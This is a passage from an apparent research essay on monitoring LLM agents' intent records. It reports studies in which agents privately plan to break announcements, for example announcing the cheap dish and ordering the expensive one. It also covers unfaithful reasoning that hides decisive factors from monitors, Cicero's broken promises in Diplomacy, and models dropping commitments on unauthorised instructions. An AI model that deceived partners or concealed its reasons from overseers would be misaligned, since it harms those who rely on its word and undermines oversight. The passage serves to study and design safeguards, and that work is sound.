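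If the same thing happened to the purchasing agent's order, the agent's company would still owe the supplier the order, but the remedy would differ because penalizing or retraining the agent wouldn't repair a faulty launcher. The monitor therefore needs the call the agent issued, the command the ordering program received, and the resulting order before it attributes a mismatch to the agent.

Yang and colleagues also built a repair called INTACT, which passes commands through a channel that the faulty program doesn't interpret, such as a file. They replayed 173 failed runs in which the path had altered a command. With the repair in place and the agent's actions unchanged, 137 succeeded. When INTACT can't deliver a command unchanged, it blocks the command and returns a message stating what did not run and why. If a purchasing agent's order was blocked on Friday, this message would allow the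 agent to call the supplier before the deadline.

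## When the real plan is formed in private

A filter compares the agent's messages with the intent record and a monitor compares its actions with the record, but neither can establish that the record causes those actions. The argument for writing messages from a record depends on the record stating what the agent will do, but the record can be false from the moment the agent writes it.

Suppose the purchasing agent enters "order 500 units on Friday" in its record. It may have written a second plan elsewhere, such as a line in its reasoning about using the supplier's quote to bargain with a rival. It may have reasons it never writes down, for example if a phrase in its instructions makes it favor the rival but its reasoning doesn't mention this. Or it may have written a plausible entry without deciding anything, and will make its choice on Friday. The first case is the only one that leaves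 text somebody could find and the only one that clearly involves deceit.

### Private plans in repeated games

Shi and colleagues collected second plans directly in *When Agents Lie*. Groups of five agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick, played the six games from the one-shot study for ten rounds at a time. The researchers ran each combination of game and group 20 times.

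Each agent's private plan, written before it announced its action, also covered how it would react to the others' announcements. Each agent was told in its prompt that no other player would see this plan, but it could reread the plan when making its final choice. Afterwards it learned what the others had done and rated its trust in each of them from 1 to 5. These ratings went into its next planning prompt.

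One sample plan in the paper is to "announce CHEAP to gain trust but actually choose EXPENSIVE for maximum payoff". The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups where every agent ran on the same model. The figures in brackets, derived from Shi and colleagues' published breakdown, are the share of those breaks in which the private plan already differed from the announcement.

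| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (over 99%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (over 99%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4.5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

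No model was honest in every game or dishonest in every game. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in Weakest Link but broke most of those it made in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, where a selfish player does best to free-ride whatever the others do, every model had privately planned more than 90% of its broken announcements. The same was true of Llama in El Farol. The Public Goods figures may be slightly too high, because an agent's action there can match neither its plan nor its announcement. The clearest exception is GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, which had planned hardly any of its breaks.

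Some of the planned breaks were strange. The Llama agents that announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one had planned this more cooperative choice all along, yet they gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07. In El Farol, where the bar is fun only if fewer than half the players go, Llama agents nearly always announced that they were going and then stayed home as planned, so the bar was empty and everybody earned nothing. This bluff seems pointless, since an agent that plans to stay home gains nothing by keeping others away.

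Other broken promises hurt the agents. In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, 98% of the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer. The payoffs show that none of them did in any of the 20 runs, so every agent lost $5. Each agent apparently expected another to volunteer.

Agents sometimes became more consistent over time without behaving any better. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. Their average payoff stayed at about 2.00, which is what players get when everyone orders the expensive dish. They had mostly changed their announcements to fit their orders.

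### How well a candid plan predicts the action

These private plans resemble an ideal intent record, because the agents had little reason to falsify them. They therefore give a rough idea of how well a record could predict an action even if the agent were completely open. In the three games with only two possible actions, the published breakdown also shows how often the final action matched the private plan:

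| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 61.5% | 68.4% | 100% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 53.7% | 64.4% | 90.5% |

The plans almost perfectly predicted agents' actions in the Diner's Dilemma, where the expensive dish gives a higher payoff whatever anyone else orders. In the other two games, the best choice depends on what the others do, and agents heard the announcements only after writing their plans. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's plan matched its action little more than half the time, while its public announcement matched in 70.8% of cases.

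So a candid record can still be a poor forecast when the agent expects to learn something relevant before acting. The purchasing agent is usually in that position, since the rival's price may arrive on Thursday. The way the researchers scored the plans may be part of the problem. Each agent also wrote down how it would react to the announcements, but the researchers compared only the one action it named. If an agent planned to volunteer unless two others offered, and it held back because two others did, it would be counted as breaking its plan. An intent record with a field for conditions could describe such a plan correctly.

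### Groups that mix models

When Shi and colleagues had agents running on different models play the Diner's Dilemma together, some did far better than others. The table shows average payoffs per round in groups where one agent ran on one model, the other four ran on another, and the single agent announced first.

| Single agent | Other four | Single agent's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
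|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When the lone Llama agent announced last, after hearing everyone else, its payoff fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to Llama treating announcements as binding while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk.

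The detailed results fit this explanation better for GPT than for Claude. Shi and colleagues counted deception in 79% of the GPT agents' decisions when they played with one Llama agent, almost all of it in their private plans. The figure for the Claude agents was only 14%, yet the Llama agent earned less with them. The payoffs imply that both groups ordered the expensive dish almost every time, and that the Llama agent chose the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. It was more generous to the group that deceived it less, so deception can't fully explain its losses.

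The pattern also depended on how many agents of each model were in the group. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each, while the GPT agents earned 1.53. Outside the Diner's Dilemma, the paper describes most gaps as small, but its detailed results include some large ones. In El Farol, a lone Claude agent earned $7.40 a round while the four Llama agents earned about 4 cents each. The Claude agent probably just went to the bar while the Llama agents stayed home.

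In the first round, about 90% of GPT and Claude agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0. They earned 2.00 in every round, so the rise in trust reflected more accurate announcements rather than higher earnings.

### Would the plans stay candid?

A filter can catch planned breaks like those in the Diner's Dilemma only if agents keep writing candid plans when they know it will read them. An agent that knows about the filter and plans to send a false message has a reason to make its written plan match the message.

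The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen, because every prompt described the plan as private. Researchers could find out by telling the agents in half of the runs that a filter will read their plans, and keeping everything else the same. If those agents broke as many announcements as the others but their plans described fewer of the breaks, the filter would mainly be making the plans less informative. If they broke fewer announcements, it would be making the agents more honest. Until someone runs such a test, the rates of over 90% are best treated as an upper estimate of what a filter could catch.

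### When the choice takes shape

Even an honest agent can't write an accurate record of a decision it hasn't made yet. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured when a choice forms. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, move through a nine-by-nine grid in which it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the model wrote its reasoning and then moved left, right, up or down.

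The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at about 98,000 points across 1,276 decisions and made it choose a move immediately. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 35%, not far above the 25% of a random guess. By the final quarter, the average was 92%. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

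In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence in which the model stated its choice. In all but one of them, the model's preference had settled before that sentence, usually by hundreds of words. For roughly the second half of its reasoning, the model was usually writing about a choice it had already made. But nobody could have known this at the time, because the researchers identified the settling point by checking afterwards that the preference never changed again.

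This suggests an agent should write its intent record after reasoning, because a record written at the start would capture little more than a first guess. At the last interruption before each move, the model's forced choice always matched the move it then made. But that move followed immediately, while the purchasing agent has to reason again on Friday, with new emails in its prompt.

Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning text affects the choice. They took the first part of the reasoning from one decision and attached it to the situation from another. The model then gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move that belonged to its actual situation. They also tried adding one sentence asserting that the model's second most likely move was correct. This always changed the choice when the most likely move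 had a probability below 70%, and it changed the choice in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

A record that the agent rereads on Friday might therefore influence what it does, even if the record didn't reflect a settled choice on Wednesday. The test sentences were in the model's reasoning, right before the choice, so a record further up in the prompt would probably have less influence. A late email that argues for the rival could also outweigh the record.

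The gap in the paper's title is between what an agent appears to believe and what it does. Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They define the gap as

R = max over a′ of E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

where a is the move the model made, g(a) is the value of the position it leads to, and E averages over the situations the model might think it is in. R is zero if the model made the best move by its own lights. It fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 with it, so reasoning brought actions closer to beliefs without closing the gap. These numbers are shaky, because the inferred values predicted only 45% of new moves correctly even after reasoning. A more intuitive illustration comes from three failures in which the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and then walked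 into it. A purchasing agent could likewise know exactly what it has promised and still not do it.

### Reading the reasoning

To catch private plans, the filter could read the agent's reasoning as well as its record. This would catch a second plan like the ones in the Diner's Dilemma, but only if the company can see the reasoning. Codex's harness, for instance, gets only a summary and an encrypted block. The supplier would still have to rely on the company to do the reading.

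Reading also can't reveal reasons that the agent never writes down. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts written reasoning as faithful only if it identifies every factor that mattered to the decision and correctly describes how they work together. A common test adds a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checks whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason acknowledged using hints less than 20% of the time. In the purchasing example, the rival's quote could sway the agent while its reasoning discusses only stock levels. Similarly, in the one-shot promise games, about half of the models' explanations for breaking an announcement never mentioned it.

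A model can leave something out of its reasoning without the rest being misleading. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work by Zaman and Srivastava suggesting that a model may omit a hint because it has limited room to write, which makes its reasoning incomplete rather than false. This distinction matters little to a supplier if the missing factor decides whether the order arrives.

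A model's written reasoning tends to be more revealing when the model needs it to get the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies with this finding, and evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A purchasing agent that schedules deliveries from twelve suppliers probably has to write out the steps. Choosing the cheaper of two quotes requires no written reasoning, so the reasoning may be least useful to a filter in the simple decisions where an agent has the strongest incentive to break a promise.

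Uncertainty is another warning sign. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that models tend to be more uncertain about their less faithful answers. If this holds for agents, their explanations are least reliable when they are unsure, for example, which of two suppliers to choose.

A company can test whether an agent's stated reasoning matches how it makes decisions. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models for self-consistency, describes a test that changes the factors a model cited as decisive and checks whether its behavior changes accordingly. Suppose the purchasing agent writes that it will order because the price of $11.50 is below its $12 limit. The company could rerun the decision in a simulation with a price of $12.50, and the agent should not order. The company could also restore the original price and add a cheap quote from the rival. If the agent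 then switches suppliers, the rival's price affects its decision even though the agent never mentioned that price in its reasoning.

Developers could train a model to pass the same test, but it might still fail another faithfulness test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares training on tests that alter the written reasoning with training on tests that make the model forget the knowledge behind a reasoning step. It finds that the two kinds of faithfulness are related but asymmetric.

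Researchers can also look for the choice inside the model instead of in its text. Okcu and colleagues could partly predict how decided the model was from its internal activity, with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based only on length. Controlling the choice this way was much harder, since pushing the activity toward a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size.

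### Restricting the executor

Another reply is to use the strict executor, which places the recorded order without consulting the model again. The supplier then gets the order the agent said it would place, even if the agent was lying on Wednesday.

This works only if the software enforces the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a design where one component writes a plan and passes it to a general-purpose executor that can depart from it. The paper calls the resulting mismatch the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap".

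The paper also distinguishes carrying out a plan badly from choosing the wrong plan. A strict executor prevents bad execution but makes a wrong plan more harmful. If the purchasing agent filled in its record before comparing the suppliers properly, the executor will turn a first guess into an order for 500 units. The company therefore has more reason to make the agent finish its reasoning, and perhaps to have a person approve large orders, before the record takes effect.

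Nor does a strict executor stop private plans that fall outside the record, such as a plan to cancel the order on Monday.

### Judging agents by their public commitments

The remaining reply is to hold the agent to what it publicly promised, regardless of what it privately intends. Computer scientists argued about this long before language models, while designing standard languages for messages between software agents. The best known were KQML and a language from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA).

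These languages defined messages by the sender's state of mind. In FIPA's language, an agent could properly inform another of something only if it believed it to be true. Researchers call this approach mentalist semantics, and its sincerity conditions resemble Searle's requirement that a speaker who makes a promise intend to keep it.

Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, asked how anyone could test whether a program obeys such a rule. The rule specifies that whenever the program sends "inform p", it must believe p. Checking this would be ordinary program verification, but nobody knew how to determine which beliefs and intentions an arbitrary program has. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) still described this as a key problem with the widely used approach.

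Wooldridge solved this by replacing belief with a notion of knowledge that refers only to the program's states. A program knows p if p is true in every possible state of the whole system in which the program's memory and position in its code are the same as now. Neither FIPA's language nor the original KQML had a message for making promises, so he added one called "commit", with which an agent guarantees that it will perform an action before some condition becomes true. The agent uses the message correctly if it knows, in this sense, that it will perform the action in time.

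In the purchasing example, this test distinguishes the model from a strict executor. If the order is in the executor's queue and no code can drop it, the executor will submit it regardless of the rest of its state. A verifier could prove this from a short program, assuming that the system keeps running. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so from almost any state it might not place the order. By Wooldridge's standard, a model that is free to choose on Friday would hardly ever be entitled to commit.

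Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, moved the meaning of messages out of the agent altogether. Anyone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whether or not they meant to. In the same way, a promise creates commitments that exist whatever the sender privately intends. Singh divides them into three parts, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas:

| Part of the promise | What the purchasing agent commits to | How to check it |
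|---|---|---|
| Objective | It will place the order | See whether the order arrives |
| Subjective | It intends to place the order | Infer its intention from other messages and actions |
| Practical | When it promises something, it can make it happen | Appeal to an authority, such as the marketplace |

Part of the meaning of a promise here is still that the agent is obliged to be sincere, and others may challenge its sincerity. Singh concludes that the subjective part is unusable in open systems, where different companies build the agents, because inferring an intention requires strong assumptions about an agent's design. The objective part needs no such assumptions, since an observer can keep a list of the commitments that the messages create and check which ones the agents fulfill.

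Singh's view appears to have gained support. According to *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026), many modern approaches define messages by publicly observable commitments rather than by beliefs and intentions. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) lists several recent systems that use commitments in communication between language-model agents, but criticizes an earlier generation for keeping no record of promises across sessions. An agent needs such a record as much as its partners do if its harness condenses its memory.

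Tang and colleagues show that this approach can also catch some bad promises before they do harm. Their checker uses an agent's words, tools and tool calls to detect empty promises, without needing a theory of what the agent intends. This covers part of Singh's practical claim, that the agent is able to do what it promises.

Language models change the old dispute in one respect, because they write down something that at least looks like an intention. The company that runs an agent can read the agent's plans and test it in simulations, so it has more evidence than Singh assumed an outsider would have. A supplier that deals with another company's agent can do neither, so Singh's objection still holds for that supplier.

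Judging an agent by its public commitments would not warn the supplier on Wednesday, before it bought its materials, whereas a reliable test of the agent's intentions would. The approach also offers little guidance about an agent with no history. And as Singh acknowledges, an agent may break any commitment. What happens then depends on further rules, which Singh calls metacommitments. For example, they might oblige the agent to do something else instead.

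## When the agent can rewrite its plan

An accurate intent record can become wrong when the agent revises its plan. If the purchasing agent finds a better offer and drops its planned order, the supplier keeps preparing for that order, even though nobody meant to deceive the supplier.

### How Cicero could be sincere and still mislead

Cicero exchanged an average of 292 messages per game, and almost any of them could change its plan, because it kept recomputing its intent and played only the latest one. (In fast online games, it saved time by reusing an intent for several outgoing messages if nothing new had arrived.)

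Much of this replanning was sensible. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, has offered England a truce. If England agrees to leave the English Channel, Cicero withdraws its fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero attacks Edinburgh. If England also demands that Cicero vacate Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

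Problems arise when a third player causes the change. Suppose Cicero plans to support England in the North Sea and tells England so. Germany then makes a better proposal, and Cicero plans instead to help Germany into the North Sea. Its messages to England and Germany each match its plan at the time, so both are sincere and can pass the filter, but England now expects support that won't come.

Nothing in the design made Cicero correct the earlier message. A separate model decided when to write and to whom, based on the board and the conversations but not on the intent. Meta's team added a rule telling Cicero to try to contact a player if its first plan of the turn involved cooperating with them, but they describe no such rule for plans to stop cooperating. The planner also considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves, so it didn't account for the harm of losing England's trust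 for the rest of the game.

What Cicero had already said could still influence its final move, but only slightly, through the second term of the score it maximized:

u(a) + 0.003 · ln τ(a)

As before, u is the expected score and τ is the imitation model's policy. Suppose Cicero has promised the move p and then finds a more profitable move b. It prefers b if

u(b) − u(p) > 0.003 · ln(τ(p) / τ(b))

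Even if people would be 1,000 times as likely to play p as b, the agent will break its promise to play p if b would raise its score by more than about 0.021, or a seventh of an average player's score.

Bakhtin and colleagues kept this weight small so that Cicero could deviate from the most humanlike move when it was a poor one. The weights Cicero used to predict other players' moves went as high as 0.3, so conversations generally affected those predictions more than its own choice of move. Even a large weight wouldn't have made its promises binding, because τ predicts what people do, and Diplomacy players sometimes break their word.

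### The North Sea case

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts of Cicero's games and found broken promises that Meta's paper had not reported. In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that France and Germany were ready to attack. One of its messages to Germany mentioned that England thought it had French support.

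In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone and soon after proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first. Its reply probably didn't report the planner's reasoning, since Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave them little control over how Cicero explained its actions.

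Cicero's developers had already explained its broken promises differently. In a public question session in December 2022, the team's MetaAI_Official account wrote that Cicero "may change its mind about what moves to make" but doesn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, added that the team could see that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plans later.

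Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its promise to England only after planning the betrayal with Germany. They also define deception without reference to what a system meant, as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. Under that definition, the fact that Cicero's plan matched its words for a few seconds doesn't rule out deception.

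But the order of the messages doesn't rule out a change of plan. Each message would have been sincere if Cicero had changed its plan twice. It may have planned to help Germany, switched to defending England during their conversation, and switched back when it next recomputed its intent.

Two more ordinary explanations are also possible. In these fast games, a separate copy of the program handled each conversation and restarted a message only when the other player in that conversation wrote, so Cicero could write to England from a plan that a message from Germany had just made obsolete. If the promise to defend England was about a later turn, Cicero had no real plan for it to match, because a model that imitates people filled in the future moves.

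The transcript isn't enough to settle this, but a log of Cicero's intent when it wrote to England might be. The promise was false when Cicero made it if that intent included helping Germany into the North Sea that turn, but sincere and later broken if it included supporting England. Goff's remark was about Cicero in general and came before Park and colleagues published the case, so we can't tell from it which of these happened.

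Either way, England relied on a promise and received no warning, so "it changed its mind" is a weak defense. But Park and colleagues' description of Cicero as "an expert liar" seems too strong. Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector flagged broken commitments about half as often in Cicero's messages to people as in people's messages to each other. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) also reports that Cicero was less deceptive than humans.

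Park and colleagues also write that repeated deception helped Cicero win the North Sea game, which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. But USC Viterbi describes experiments in which researchers restricted Cicero's messages or silenced it, and its high scores did not change significantly. So its lies, if they were lies, probably contributed little to its overall success.

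Jonathan May, one of those researchers, goes further and calls what Cicero says over the course of a game "garbage" that doesn't reflect what it is doing. His claim is hard to reconcile with the expert ratings, in which 93% of Cicero's messages matched its current plan. It is more plausible if applied only to Cicero's talk about long-term alliances, which it didn't plan.

### When an agent should reconsider

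Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions need some stability, because people don't have time to reconsider everything at every moment, and nobody can coordinate with someone whose plans are always open. He thinks they should still reconsider if the facts turn out to differ in important ways from what they assumed. He judges whether keeping a plan is reasonable partly by the person's habits of reconsidering, so someone with sensible habits can reasonably stick to a plan they would have dropped if they had reconsidered it.

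Cicero's plans had very little stability. It compared its options again after each incoming message, even if the message was unimportant. Because its planner sampled the moves it considered, a new search could find a different best move when nothing relevant had changed. A general-purpose agent has a similar weakness, since it chooses each tool call afresh.

*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines persistence more exactly. An agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is impossible. In a weaker version, the agent may also drop the goal if it stops believing the reason for it.

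"Intention Is Choice with Commitment" introduces the problem through a story about a household robot whose owner asks for a beer. The robot agrees but doesn't bring one, saying it decided to do something else. The manufacturer makes it more committed, and it then brings a beer even after the owner has said never mind. After another repair, the owner asks for the last beer in the house. The robot fetches the bottle, smashes it and leaves, because its commitment ends once the goal is impossible, and smashing the bottle makes it so.

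Suppose the purchasing agent intends to order from the supplier because that supplier is the cheapest. When a cheaper offer arrives on Thursday, that reason disappears, and the weaker version allows the agent to drop the order. The weaker version describes rational purchasing well, but it doesn't help the supplier. The smashed bottle example illustrates another risk, since an agent could spend its whole budget with the rival and then truthfully report that it can't afford the order.

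Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguish three strategies for keeping intentions.

| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until | After the cheaper offer |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has achieved it | Orders from the original supplier |
| Single-minded | It believes it has achieved it, or no longer believes it is possible | Orders from the original supplier if it still can |
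| Open-minded | It believes it has achieved it, or no longer has the goal | May switch to the rival |

A blind agent would keep trying to order from a supplier that had gone out of business. An open-minded agent is more sensible but can abandon the supplier as soon as its own goals change. None of the three strategies depends on whom the agent has told about its plans, so a developer who wants others to be able to rely on the agent needs further rules.

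### Rules for changing an intent record

Any such rule requires the harness to keep old versions of the record. The agent should be able to add a new version, with a time and a reason, but not overwrite an old one. Otherwise, a monitor that checks the record on Saturday would find only the plan "order nothing", which matches what the agent did, and couldn't detect that the plan had changed.

The harness also has to repeat the filter's check whenever the record changes. Let R′ be the set of actions that the new version allows, and M the set of actions that fit an earlier message. If R′ lies inside M, the revision is harmless for that message. For example, the agent can lower its maximum price from $12 to $11.80 if the supplier has already confirmed $11.50. If R′ doesn't lie inside M, the recipient may be relying on something that is no longer true.

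Suppose the supplier has confirmed a price of $11.50 per unit, and on Thursday evening a rival offers the same 500 units at $10 each. Switching would save the company $750. The supplier would be $400 worse off than if the sale went ahead, or $1,000 worse off if it didn't learn of the switch until Friday evening. The table compares each outcome with completing the original order.

| Rule | What the agent does | Company | Supplier |
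|---|---|---|---|
| None | Switches without telling the supplier | +$750 | −$1,000 |
| Freeze the record | Places the original order | $0 | $0 |
| Revise only for stated reasons | Places the original order, unless a better price is a stated reason | $0 | $0 |
| Notify everyone who was told | Switches and warns the supplier on Thursday | +$750 | −$400 |
| Obtain a release | Pays the supplier $500 to release it, then switches | +$250 | +$100 |

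Freezing the record is the simplest rule and, combined with a strict executor, the most reliable. It costs the company $750 here, and other cases could be much worse. If a flood closes the company's warehouse on Thursday, the company will still receive 500 units it can't store, even though the supplier might have agreed to delay them. A typing error that turns 500 into 5,000 would also become permanent. An agent that can't revise its record has good reason to announce its plans as late as possible, which gives the supplier less time to prepare.

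The developer can avoid the worst of these outcomes by letting the agent revise its plan only for listed reasons, such as a product recall, a closed warehouse or a missed supplier deadline. But every listed reason is also a condition on the original promise. If the agent may switch for a better price, its Wednesday message should have said that it would order 500 units unless it found a cheaper offer. Someone other than the agent should confirm the reason, because a language model can easily write a plausible one. The rule should also exclude reasons the agent caused, such as an empty budget.

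A duty to notify lets the agent change its plan but limits the damage. The harness can hold back the new version until everyone on the record's list of recipients has been warned, so the warning doesn't depend on the model remembering to send it. The rule also needs a deadline, because a warning at 4:59 p.m. on Friday would be little help to the supplier. Even a prompt warning doesn't release the agent from its promise, and the supplier still loses $400.

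In the North Sea case, this duty would have required Cicero to tell England that the promise no longer held, and England could then have defended itself. The attack would probably have failed, so a developer who wanted to win at Diplomacy would be unlikely to choose this duty. A company that buys from the same suppliers every month has more to gain from it.

Requiring a release lets the supplier decide whether the promise ends. In the example, any payment between $400 and $750 leaves both sides better off than completing the original order. But the supplier could refuse, demand nearly the whole saving, or take until Monday to answer. A developer can make the rule less rigid by letting the agent withdraw with notice until the supplier confirms the price, and requiring a release only after that.

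A sensible default would be to require a warning for stated intentions and a release for commitments, with a freeze only when the other side can't adapt in time. The company should still be able to stop its agent in an emergency, whatever the record contains. But stopping the agent doesn't release the company from the promise, so it would still owe the supplier the order or some remedy.

### Who can release a promise

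An agent that needs to be released from a promise has to recognize when that has happened. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, a study from October 2026, tests this in simulated workplace chats. A team member asks the agent to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a meeting room when the agenda is final. The agent always promises to do it in the same words. Someone then cancels the request, and the agent later gets an automatic message that the agenda is final.

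The cancellation may come from Alice, a colleague she has chosen to decide for her, an unrelated colleague, her manager or a bot. By the study's standard, only Alice, somebody she names, or somebody the company's policy authorizes can release the agent, so a manager's rank alone isn't enough. In half of the chats, the agent's instructions include a policy that states this rule and requires the agent to check other cancellations with the requester. The table shows results without and with that policy.

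| Model | Carried out a released promise | Dropped a promise without asking, after a cancellation by somebody who couldn't release it | Told the requester that their delegate had cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 62% | 18% → 13% | 4% → 16% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% → 43% | 19% → 5% | 19% → 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% → 25% | 61% → 56% | 12% → 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 8% | 64% → 21% | 3% → 26% |
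| gpt-6-luna | 21% → 49% | 58% → 24% | 0% → 40% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% → 0% | 28% → 1% | 0% → 88% |

Without the policy, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged Alice's direct cancellation but still booked the room a few turns later, when the agenda was final, in 69% of cases. This is the same mistake the robot made when it brought the unwanted beer. Qwen3.8-27B never booked the room after Alice cancelled directly, but it dropped the promise in 89% of cases when an unrelated colleague told it to.

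The models dropped some promises because they forgot them. Llama failed to carry out 64% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, so its 61% in the table doesn't show that it was obeying the wrong people. gpt-6-luna failed to carry out 36% of its uncancelled promises, and Qwen3.8-27B failed to carry out 31%.

Without the policy, most models also let an unrelated colleague revive a promise that Alice had cancelled. When the colleague said to go ahead after all, five of the six models went ahead in at least two thirds of cases, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%.

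The last column suggests that developers can't rely on models to notify people unprompted. Even when instructed to tell the requester, four of the six models did so in fewer than half of the relevant cases. These figures are less certain than the others because the language model that judged the notifications agreed only moderately with a human annotator (kappa = 0.64).

The researchers also tested what a written record should contain. Most models were less likely to drop a promise on the wrong person's word when shown an entry that identified the promise and the person it was owed to. But Gemma then carried out 74% of the promises it had been released from, up from 53%, apparently because the entry still listed them as open. Adding the release to the entry reduced this to 32%. An intent record therefore needs one field for whether the promise is still in force and another for who changed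 that status.

When the models kept such a record themselves, four of the five tested almost stopped carrying out released promises. But without the policy, they recorded a release in 42% to 85% of cases where the speaker had no right to give one. The record made their behavior more consistent with what they had written, even when it was wrong. With both the record and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone. Qwen3.5-9B improved only from 44% to 48%.

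These results favor letting the harness control the release field. It has a record of which account sent each message, so it can reject a direct cancellation from the wrong person without relying on the model. Hints such as "looks like we won't need the room after all" still require interpretation. The chats were scripted, and most runs had the models' extended reasoning switched off. Switching it on cut Gemma's rate of carrying out released promises from 53% to 9% but made the smaller models more likely to drop promises when the wrong person cancelled them.

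The purchasing agent's position is harder than the meeting-room agent's because it made its promise to an outsider. Suppose a colleague at its company writes that they've found a cheaper supplier and the agent shouldn't go ahead with the order. The colleague may well have the authority to stop the purchase, but only the supplier can release the company from its promise. The agent should then stop the purchase, mark the promise as still owed, and make sure someone tells the supplier.

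### Replacing the model

A company can also change what its agent will do without touching the record, by replacing the agent's language model. Suppose the purchasing agent's company switches to a cheaper model on Thursday night and loads the same instructions, memory and intent record. The record still contains the order for 500 units, so no revision rule will trigger, but a different model now decides whether to place the order.

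Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, compared three models given the same external files. The files described a compliance-minded assistant and three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners. The researchers first asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a multiple-choice workplace decision from one of 12 regulated fields and challenged its answer. Another language model scored the responses.

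| Model | Professed strong commitment to policy | Broke policy after the challenge | Effect of the files on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 6.2% | −0.2 points |
| Gemma4-31B | 100% | 2.9% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 5.5% | +1.2 points |

Every model professed strong commitment in every run, so their answers didn't predict which model would comply more often. The violation rates of 3% to 6% are each model's own baseline, and replacing a model didn't cause them. The effect of a replacement is the difference between two models' violation rates, which was 3.3 percentage points between GLM and Gemma and 2.5 between Gemma and DeepSeek. The 2.5-point difference is barely distinguishable from zero, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. GLM and DeepSeek differed by 0.7 points, no more than might be expected from running the same model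 twice.

The files helped Gemma but had no clear effect on the other two models, so an intent record that reliably steers one model might have much less influence on the model that replaces it. Kang and colleagues also added a note that the agent's infrastructure had changed but its values had not, but this made no significant difference.

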